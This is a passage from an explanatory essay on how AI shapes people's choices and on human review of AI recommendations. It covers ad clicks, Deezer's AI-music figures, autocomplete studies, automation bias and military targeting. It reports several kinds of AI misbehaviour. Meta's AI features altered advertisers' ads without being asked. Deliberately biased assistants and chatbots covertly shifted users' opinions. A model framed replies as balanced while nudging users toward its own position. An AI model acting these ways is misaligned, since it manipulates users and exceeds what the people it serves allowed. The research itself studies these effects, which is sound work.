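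### Clicks, quality and labels

Designs from Daviet and Nishimura's system could also get more clicks than those from an AI that aimed only for good looks. So the most attractive design doesn't always get the most clicks, and market response is a poor substitute for judgements of quality. Clicks are also a narrow measure, since more than 99% of views in the sibling study didn't lead to one. An ad could gain a few clicks while making people who don't click think less of the business.

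Blind tests don't always measure quality either. In a 2025 survey for the music streaming service Deezer, people heard two AI-generated songs and one human-made song, and 97% couldn't tell which was which. Wendel (2026) repeats this result in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, an announcement for Deezer. The result doesn't show which songs people liked. If success meant labelling all three songs correctly, listeners also did worse than chance, since tossing a coin for each song would succeed 12.5% of the time and only 3% of listeners succeeded. Perhaps most listeners assumed that the songs were human-made, or the survey counted "not sure" as a failure.

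These findings are also hard to apply to longer work. In *How and for whom using generative AI affects creativity*, Sun et al. (2025) note that most experiments on language models and creativity took place online or in a lab, and almost all used single, isolated tasks. They doubt that the results carry over to workplaces where people handle several tasks at once. An ad is one picture and a few words, so AI can do well at it without having to keep a character's coat the same for twenty minutes of film. The writer of the swimming-pool article also has to get facts right, which clicks don't measure.

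Audiences respond differently when they know AI was involved. In research by Lee and colleagues, disclosing to viewers that AI had made an ad reduced clicks by 31%, The Decoder reports. If the same loss applied to the AI ads that had been 19% ahead of the experts' ads, disclosure would put them about 18% behind (1.19 × 0.69 ≈ 0.82).

The sibling ads show a similar penalty without a label, but the cause is less clear because pictures that look AI-generated may be worse. A label doesn't change the picture, so the loss of clicks almost certainly comes from what viewers think about AI.

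Listeners seem to care how much of the work AI did. In the *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* of 9,000 people in eight countries (Wendel, 2026), 54% called it unacceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to create a full track with little human involvement, while 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering. In the United States, the share who see AI as a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 percentage points in a year, to 37%.

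However, these are statements about principles, and people may act differently when they like a song. In the survey, 61% of music streaming users said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity.

### How much music is fully generated

Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. Its figures for 2026 are easy to confuse because each is a share of something different:

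| What Deezer counted | Share |
| --- | --- |
| New tracks that were fully AI-generated, on peak days | Over 50% |
| Streams that went to such tracks | 1–3% |
| Streams of such tracks that were fraudulent, in 2025 | Up to 85% |
| New subscribers from other services with at least one such track in their library, in October | Nearly 57% |
| Surveyed streaming users who thought they had none in their playlists | 74% |

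If the fraud rate is still at its 2025 peak, genuine listening to fully generated music accounts for between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams, even though these tracks can make up half of a day's uploads.

The upload figure mainly shows how easy it has become to make a track, since someone who generates 500 songs in an afternoon adds as much to it as 500 bands with one song each. The streaming figure isn't a fair measure of how much people like the music, because Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. In July 2026, Deezer also began to delete fully generated tracks that attract fraudulent plays or that nobody has played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*.

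Many people probably have AI music without knowing it. If the last two figures in the table applied to the same people, at least 31% would have a fully AI-generated track and believe that they had none. But the first figure covers about 53,000 people who had just switched to Deezer, while the second covers survey respondents in eight countries. A single AI track in a library of thousands is also weak evidence of what somebody listens to. The switchers brought their libraries with them, though, so the tracks must have been on other services too.

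All of these numbers come from Deezer, which also licenses its detection software to other companies and so gains from concern about AI music.

### What a platform can check

Deezer labels only music that it classes as fully AI-generated. Its software learns from examples to recognise traces that generators leave in the sound. Wendel states that the software detects tracks from the most widely used generators, including Suno and Udio, and that it has become better at detecting AI music without examples from the tool that made it.

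Detecting generated audio can show where a song's sound came from, but not who made the creative choices. A songwriter might write the lyrics, specify the structure and work through fifty versions in Suno before choosing one. Deezer would presumably label that song as fully generated because the sound is entirely synthetic, even though it came from an assisted workflow. Another musician might ask a chatbot for the lyrics, melody and chords, then sing and play them as written. That recording has no generated sound to detect, although AI made most of the creative choices.

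Outsiders also can't easily check how accurate the software is. Deezer says it filters 99.9% of AI-created music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). If that is the share of AI tracks it catches, about 90 of the 90,000 created each day get through. But Deezer can calculate such a rate only for tracks whose origin it already knows, and a new generator may leave different traces. The figure also doesn't show how often the software mislabels human-made music as AI-created. With 90,000 human-made tracks a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mislabel 900 of them.

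Listeners want more labelling than this software can provide. In the 2026 survey, 80% agreed that platforms should clearly label both fully generated and AI-assisted music. In France, slightly more people wanted labels for assisted music (90%) than for fully generated music (88%). To label assisted music, a platform would usually have to rely on what the artist declares, because no one can tell from the finished sound who came up with the chorus.

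A single label for any use of AI would also hide a difference many listeners care about. A singer who used AI to master a recording would get the same label as someone who typed one line into a generator. The switch for hiding AI music that Deezer has promised for the end of 2026 covers only fully generated tracks.

### Plans for fully automated advertising

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, wants AI to do most of the work of advertising. Under a plan that the Wall Street Journal revealed, a business would supply a product picture and a budget goal. AI would then make the images, video and text, choose which users to target and suggest how much to spend, Social Media Today reported. Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026* gives the end of 2026 as the target.

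By late 2026, Meta had announced most of the parts needed to fully automate advertising. In June it introduced a tool that lets marketers create, test and launch campaigns, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's AI push at Cannes Lions highlights social's automation race*. *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes an October expansion of Meta's business assistant, which will let it generate parts of ads, update targeting and change budgets. Meta is also testing a way for brands to upload their strategy and tone guidelines. With these tools, an advertiser could make a few planning decisions in advance and leave the rest to AI. Whether this counts as full automation depends on whether anyone approves the ads before they run.

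AI sometimes changes creative work without a person's involvement. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, reports that the online bookseller Bookshop.org found an illustration in one of its Meta ads that nobody at the company had made. An account update had switched on an AI feature, which altered an ad that people had designed. The agency Exverus also found AI-generated images, translated text and extra links in its clients' campaigns, sometimes where nobody had enabled the features.

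Such changes turn a human-made ad into an AI-modified one, and AI-modified ads brought no significant gain in the study by Lee and colleagues. Newer models may do better, and Meta can test changes on far more people than the researchers could. But an advertiser might have refused a change if asked, even if it raises clicks.

Meta's new terms, in force since October 30, reportedly make advertisers solely responsible for what its AI creates or changes in their ads, even when Meta turned the AI feature on. Advertisers accept the terms by continuing to use the service. They can therefore be responsible for an image they didn't request or see.

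Meta has been more cautious with one of its own AI agents. Its engineers found that the agent worked in demonstrations but made things up in real use, so they split its work among 14 specialised agents and used a language model for reasoning in only one of seven steps. About two-thirds of the system's changes now go through without significant human edits. People presumably still correct the remaining third, whereas Exverus had to make its corrections after the ads had gone live.

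## Do people notice how far AI shapes their choices?

When Meta's AI altered an ad for Bookshop.org, Bookshop.org could see the change as soon as it looked. People find it harder to notice AI's influence on their own choices, because they have no original version to compare the result with. In most experiments, people underestimate this influence, though they can usually tell how much choice they had.

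### How a suggestion moves someone who can refuse it

Suppose the writer of the swimming-pool article uses a word processor that completes sentences. The writer types "The pools are closing because" and pauses, and the program suggests "councils have cut their budgets" in grey. The writer can accept the suggestion by pressing one key or reject it by typing anything else, and so has full formal control over every word.

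The suggestion can still change the article. It acts as a default, because it ends up on the page if the writer does almost nothing. Accepting it saves the effort of composing a sentence, and perhaps of checking whether budgets are to blame. A writer who rejects it may still anchor on it and write about some other kind of cut. If every suggestion is about money, the writer might never consider that the buildings are simply old.

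People often leave AI-written text unchanged even when it is meant to express their own opinions. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political propositions. An AI model then wrote a paragraph for them, and they had to edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly lightly.

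Many of the paragraphs may have been accurate enough to leave alone. But people edited fewer than 30% even when the AI's only input was a rating from 0 to 100 of how strongly they agreed. In those cases the AI had to make up the reasons, and most people accepted them as their own.

The range of options can also be narrower than it looks. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), four current models wrote 20,000 stories, and 88.3% of them contained at least one of 11 words, which included characters' names, places and professions. Someone who gets a story about Elias in a lighthouse can reject it, but can't tell from one conversation that other people are getting Elias too.

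### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it suggest text in favor of social media to some of these participants and text against it to the rest.

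People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in any given sentence. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The critical assistant moved opinion about as much in the other direction.

Saving effort explains part of the assistant's influence. The assistant influenced posts most when people finished in under 160 seconds, and about half as much when they took four to six minutes. But most people didn't accept everything it suggested, since they wrote 63% of their sentences without its help.

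Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed thought its suggestions were unbalanced. About a third of those who agreed said it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with a fifth of those who disagreed.

Some of the same researchers have since repeated the experiment with newer models, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. They used GPT-3.5 with 1,485 people and GPT-4 with another 1,097, on subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty. People who saw the biased suggestions moved towards the AI's position, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale in the first experiment. In the second, the researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could see individuals change their minds. Roughly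 three-quarters still called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

About 30% of people in the first experiment accepted no suggestions and wrote every word themselves, yet the shift appeared among them as well. Measuring influence by how much AI text a person keeps would therefore miss the effect on them. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect, so the suggestions seem to do more than supply information. One possible explanation is that people infer what they think from what they have just written.

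Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, made no difference. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. That probably helps, but it doesn't protect completely against the bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people gave their own answer on whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their answer on about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed.

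Researchers deliberately biased all of these assistants, and the writing experiments measured opinions only in the short term. Ordinary chatbots may have a milder version of the same problem. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) gives examples in which two users with opposite leanings ask for advice and get replies with the same even-handed framing, but both replies push the user towards the model's own position. A user who sees only one of these replies has little reason to suspect that it favours a side.

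### Better stories that are more alike

AI can also influence a group in a way that none of its members could notice. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

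| Compared with writing alone | One idea on offer | Up to five ideas on offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (such as suitability for the audience and chance of publication) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, as a share of the range among people who wrote alone | +10.7% | +8.9% |

Writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity gained most from the AI, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing. Offering writers more ideas barely reduced how similar their stories were, possibly because they stopped early, after 2.5 ideas on average, or because the ideas were alike. Stories written with AI were also about 5% closer to the AI's ideas than stories written without it, which is consistent with anchoring.

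The writers didn't seem to notice either effect. Those with access to AI rated their own stories no more novel or useful than those without it rated theirs, although readers saw a difference. The writers couldn't have noticed the similarity, because each saw only their own story.

The finding has held up in other kinds of work. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites an experiment in which ideas brainstormed with ChatGPT were more similar to one another than ideas people came up with without it. It also cites three studies in which human essays added two to eight times as much to the diversity of the whole collection as GPT-4's did. These studies tested new tasks and did not repeat the earlier work with newer models.

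The best evidence for newer models comes from stories that AI wrote alone. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared ten models with human writers on Reddit and found that the models' stories were consistently more alike. Telling a model what to avoid or raising its temperature did little to make its stories more varied. So the cause of the similarity remains, but a person working with a 2026 model might follow its ideas more or less closely than Doshi and Hauser's writers followed GPT-4's.

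The loss of variety probably isn't inevitable. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that giving the AI varied personas can reduce the loss. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies covered only a few fixed combinations of AI, task and users, and mostly showed that diversity can fall.

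AI suggestions can also pull people towards another culture. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Some got sentence completions from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The Indians wrote more like the Americans when they used the autocomplete suggestions. Their choices of things like food became more Western, and they described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. The suggestions also saved them less effort than they saved the Americans. The experiment was small, with only 24 Indians writing without AI, and newer models may adapt better to the person using them. But people have less chance to correct this with autocomplete than with a chatbot, because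 they can't tell autocomplete whom they are writing for.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

If a few suggestions can move opinions within minutes, a chatbot that people use every day might move them much further. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned some of the voters to a version that argued against their view on universal basic income (regular payments to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used a neutral version for the same eight weeks, and some of these finished with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

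The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could easily be chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely opinions vary) for the covert argument and 0.36 for the open conversation.

The chatbot's covert arguments failed to persuade people partly because it rarely made them. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings. But rarity can't fully explain the failure, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who did get the arguments, and those who got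 more of them were no more persuaded. A typical covert conversation contained about 54 words in sentences about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

This seems to contradict the autocomplete experiments, but a test from the four introductory weeks suggests that the effect depends on whether people are working on the subject at the time. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave both sides. The chatbot that praised it moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, close to the roughly 0.2 in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues on the same subject. About 0.10 remained three weeks later. A passing remark about basic income in a chat about holiday budgets is easy to ignore, whereas an autocomplete suggestion arrives while someone is deciding what to say about the subject.

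A company would therefore find it hard to change voters' minds through everyday chats without being noticed. This is less reassuring for the magazine writer, who may spend a whole afternoon writing about pool closures with an assistant that keeps suggesting council budgets.

People also noticed the covert persuasion a little. On five-point scales, they rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher for "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 points higher for bias than people who used the neutral version did. Measured in standard deviations, the covert persuasion raised suspicion more than it changed opinions. But participants knew that they were in a study and that they might come across persuasive material, so ordinary users might be less alert.

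### Does feeling in control mean being in control?

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of having caused and controlled an action and its result. One common measure is self-report, such as asking people to rate how far they caused something from 0 to 4. The other is intentional binding. When people press a key and hear a beep half a second later, they tend to underestimate the gap, but they don't underestimate it in this way if something else moves their finger. Researchers can therefore ask people to estimate the gap and treat a short estimate as a sign that they felt in control, without mentioning control.

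Psychologists disagree about what binding measures. Some treat it as a sign of a feeling of agency that arises before any reflection. Others think people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time than they are, in which case binding shows only that people sense a causal link.

The two measures can differ. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), 50 people played a simple game in which a character moved left or right to win or lose points. In some rounds, players chose the direction with an arrow key. In others, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. In both cases, a computer voice announced the direction before the character moved.

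Players perceived the gap between their key press and the voice as about 42 milliseconds shorter than it was, after adjustment for the length of the gap. The gap between the voice and the movement showed no such effect. Didion and colleagues conclude that people instinctively feel agency over the computer's response to an instruction, but not over the final outcome. The evidence about the final outcome is fairly weak, because the computer produced both the voice and the movement. Having players estimate the whole gap from key press to movement would have been a more direct test.

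Binding was also about the same whether the player or the computer had picked the direction, so it didn't track effective control, meaning whether the player's choice determined the outcome. Self-reports did track it, since players mostly said they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction and mostly said they hadn't when the computer had chosen it.

But the game made this easy, since the character went left when the player pressed left. When the link between action and result is less obvious, people may rely on what they are told. Didion and colleagues describe an older experiment in which people worked with a computer to start a tone. Participants said they had caused the tone when the researchers told them they had, but they showed less sign of binding than people who had a human partner.

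In writing, too, people can tell roughly how much control they had. For *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), Draxler, Werner and colleagues had 30 people produce postcards from New York in four ways: writing one themselves, changing up to 30 words of one by GPT-3, choosing one of three by GPT-3, and accepting one by GPT-3 unchanged. They felt most in control when they wrote the card and less when they edited one. Choosing from three felt no different from accepting one unchanged, which roughly matches how little the choice contributes, since it supplies less than 2 bits of information.

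People can feel that a text belongs to someone else and still sign it. Participants tended to say that all three kinds of AI postcard should belong to the AI rather than to them. But when they published the cards online and filled in a blank author field, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI for each kind.

This isn't necessarily dishonest, since people also sign printed greeting cards, and several participants saw the AI as just a tool. The form also had a big effect on whether people credited the AI. When Draxler and colleagues gave 96 other people a menu of possible authors that included AI, 71 credited the AI for a card it had written. Some people who left AI out of a blank field would probably have named it if the form had listed it, so a signature is poor evidence of who people think wrote a text.

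People's sense of control therefore matches their effective control only where they can see the effect of their choices. They know whether they could edit the postcard or pick the direction, but they seldom know what they would have written without the suggestions. Their memory of who did what is also unreliable. The travel planners lowered their ratings of their own part after seeing CoTrace's analysis. The magazine writer who accepts "councils have cut their budgets" feels in control because the suggestion was easy to refuse. If the assistant had suggested energy prices, the writer would probably have felt the same, and the article might have blamed those instead.

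## Do human reviewers change what AI recommends?

Reviewers often change what AI recommends, and in some studies they override more than a quarter of its recommendations. But a recommendation can also change the reviewer's decision. To find out who has effective control, researchers have to compare the decisions people make after seeing a recommendation with those they make without it, or after seeing a different one.

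### Why reviewers accept bad advice

A loan officer who signs the refusal of a baker's loan application has formal control over the decision, but may not use it because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when available evidence shows it is wrong. The officer might refuse a good applicant because the software recommended it, or miss a fraud because the software did not flag it.

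Reliable software can make this problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review in which people made more of these mistakes with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. An officer who has just checked 200 sound recommendations has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* warns managers not to assume that reliability solves the problem.

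AI advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, but those with access to AI almost never did. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised mistakes, people with AI declined more often, but still far less than those without it. For a loan officer, saying "I don't know" would mean asking the applicant for more documents before deciding.

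Even an unbiased reviewer may lack the time to study every file, or may never learn of facts such as the roadworks that cut the baker's takings.

Reviewers sometimes avoid learning why an AI made its recommendation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with an AI system that predicted defaults. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

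Reviewers may also fear blame. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. If the officer overrides a refusal and the baker defaults, the file shows who approved the loan. But if the officer accepts the refusal, nobody finds out whether the baker would have repaid.

Suppose the officer thinks that the recommendation is wrong with probability p. Let F be the blame for following a wrong recommendation, and O the blame for overriding a right one. An officer who cared only about blame would override when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × O, which means when

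p > O / (O + F).

If the penalty for wrongly overriding the software is four times the penalty for wrongly following it, an officer has to be more than 80% sure that a refusal is a mistake before overriding it. An officer who is 70% sure will still sign the refusal.

### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust software too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

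*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. They also made the separate mistake of treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own information. A radiologist and an AI system looking at the same X-ray may both be misled by the same shadow, so their agreement should reassure the radiologist less than agreement between two unrelated pieces of evidence would.

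The same group of people can trust AI both too much and too little. In *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles answered 45 questions about the rules for food benefits. Most saw chatbot suggestions, and the researchers controlled how many were wrong. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut the caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds. On hard questions, caseworkers without a chatbot scored 22%, and those whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, although they could have scored 100% by copying it.

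These caseworkers had to answer without looking anything up, so they often had no good way to tell which suggestions to trust. A general instruction to be more sceptical would lead them to reject more correct suggestions as well as more wrong ones.

### Correcting an obvious mistake

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether reviewers miss errors even when they are easy to find. In a preregistered experiment, with the plan published in advance, they showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. A list next to it showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out that the exercise deserved an 8 or, in other versions, a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from a colleague or an AI system, then asked for the teacher's own mark.

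| Deserved mark | Average error after a colleague's 5 | Average error after an AI's 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 (the 5 is too harsh) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 2 (the 5 is too lenient) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from AI rather than a colleague. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22% of the error with a colleague's mark. The unadjusted difference, shown in the table, is 0.20 points. When the mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference.

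The AI label accounts for only a small part of the problem. Leaving the mark of 5 unchanged would have put a teacher 3 points out. Teachers corrected only about half of that error when the mark was too harsh and even less when it was too lenient, regardless of who had supposedly given it. They seem to have anchored on the 5 much as writers anchor on a first draft.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect of the label mostly to teachers' belief in the AI's competence. This explanation is doubtful, because teachers rated the AI as less competent than a human colleague in both versions. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, and may have used them to justify that mark.

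### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians from nine countries who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or enemy. They then usually got advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

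In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0% of the time, and the cadets did so 3.9% of the time. These rates include rounds in which the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

Military training may explain the difference, but this comparison can't establish that. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The public also got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77%. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this, but people who are close to guessing have good reason to take advice.

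The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way (8.5% compared with 4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference.

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of these rounds for both groups. That figure seems to include everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, even if the answer was already right, so it doesn't show that people reject good advice nearly half the time.

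### Similar override rates, different effects

Planted errors test whether people catch mistakes, but measuring how far ordinary recommendations influence reviewers requires knowing what they would have decided without AI. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, had 228 evaluators screen 48 entries to a competition for ideas to make healthcare fairer, with a timer of two and a half minutes for each entry. About a third of the evaluators were experts, and most of the others were students. They worked without AI, saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or saw the recommendation with written reasons.

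| How often evaluators' decisions matched GPT-4's | No AI advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Entries GPT-4 would pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Entries GPT-4 would fail | 38% | about 60% | 65% |

Evaluators who couldn't see GPT-4's recommendation disagreed with it 46% of the time, while those who saw only the recommendation overrode it 27% of the time. The advice therefore removed about four in ten of the disagreements, so the override rate alone makes the review look more independent than it was. Of every 100 entries that GPT-4 recommended failing, people working alone would have passed 62. Those who saw the recommendation passed about 40, and those who also saw the reasons for it passed 35.

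GPT-4's written reasons influenced evaluators most on matters of opinion. When it recommended failing an entry on subjective grounds, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they also saw the reasons. A later analysis, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the AI without improving their decisions.

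Some of this influence came from people, though. GPT-4 would have failed 28 of the 48 entries because the researchers, like the bank analyst who picks a cut-off, had set a strict threshold. That threshold reflected the organisers' wish to screen out more than half of submissions.

American judges override algorithms about as often, but with a different result. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on software that predicts whether defendants will miss a court date or commit another crime. In the only randomised trial in real courts, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time. Yet *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving judges the software had little overall effect on their decisions, so many who followed a recommendation would probably have decided the same way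 without it.

The judges and evaluators overrode AI at similar rates (30% and 27%), although AI changed many of the evaluators' decisions and few of the judges'.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges rely too much on risk-assessment tools, and in Virginia the software's influence decreased over time. But most of these tools use older statistical methods to produce a risk score. A chatbot that writes a persuasive paragraph about each defendant might have more influence.

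Overriding the software isn't always good, either. In Virginia, judges' departures from its advice led to longer sentences for Black defendants. Lee and colleagues report that Kentucky judges overrode recommended bail terms to impose harsher ones more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

### Two scores for the same applicant

Lee and colleagues tested whether a different score would change a decision. During the 2021–22 admissions cycle, staff at a selective American university used a score from 1 to 10 to help decide which applications to look at first. The researchers trained two similarly accurate models, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. They scored all 19,545 applicants with both models and showed staff one of the two scores at random.

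The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and the average gap between those scores was about two points. Applicants were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often when the higher score was shown, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference didn't grow consistently as the gap widened.

This is good evidence that the staff didn't simply obey the score. But only about 4% of the applicants with differing scores got in, and the margin of error leaves room for an effect of one percentage point, or about a quarter of their chance of admission.

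The result could also mean either that the staff ignored the score or that they relied on it but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same. The score set no cut-off, so it was not a recommendation, and the staff also had essays and letters to read. A loan officer who sees "refuse" and little else has much less information to weigh against the software's recommendation.

### What an override rate leaves out

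A low override rate may mean that the model is good or that the reviewer isn't paying attention. The rate also counts every change equally. If an AI gives a 5 to work that deserves an 8, a teacher who raises the mark to 6 has overridden the AI, even though the mark is still two points too low.

Seeded errors can help show whether reviewers accept recommendations because the model is good or because they aren't paying attention. An organisation adds recommendations it knows are wrong, counts how many the reviewers catch, and withdraws the rest before they do harm.

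Suppose a bank's officers review 1,000 real AI recommendations and override 20, all correctly. The bank also plants 50 errors for them to catch. It can then estimate the total number of real errors by dividing the 20 the officers caught by the share of planted errors they caught.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Override rate on real recommendations | 2% | 2% |
| Planted errors caught | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
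| Estimated real errors | 20 / 0.9 ≈ 22 | 20 / 0.1 = 200 |
| Estimated real errors missed | About 2 | 180 |

Planting errors to test bank officers works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Banks would probably be tempted to plant obvious errors, which would make their officers look more careful than they are. They also need to track how often officers reject recommendations known to be right, since an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

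In practice, human reviewers may be least effective when an AI's recommendations most need correcting. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

Records of reviewers' effort, such as clicks, are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Lane and colleagues found that when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on factual grounds, evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to override it. Closer checking may have helped them find mistakes, or they may have checked more closely because they already disagreed with GPT-4.

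### Decisions in seconds

When reviewers work fast enough, their attitude to the software hardly matters. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments, and the doctors could sign off the denials in batches.

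Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. If that figure is right, the doctors' control over these denials was almost entirely formal, and a low override rate would not show whether the software was accurate.

Military commanders also use AI to decide faster. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, an Army unit used it to do with 20 people what had taken more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran that began in February 2026, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

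Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every minute and a half. Many people can work on different targets at once, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each.

One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and the cause is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By late November, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

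A human made the final decision, which establishes formal control but doesn't explain why they approved the strike. If the intelligence was out of date and nobody in the chain knew it, even a careful reviewer could have approved the strike. If someone raised a warning and others ignored it, people had the information but failed to use it. Kahn and colleagues add that commanders can build too much trust in AI into standard procedures, in which case the fault lies with the organisation rather than an individual operator's bias.

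### Does a human reviewer excuse a bad system?

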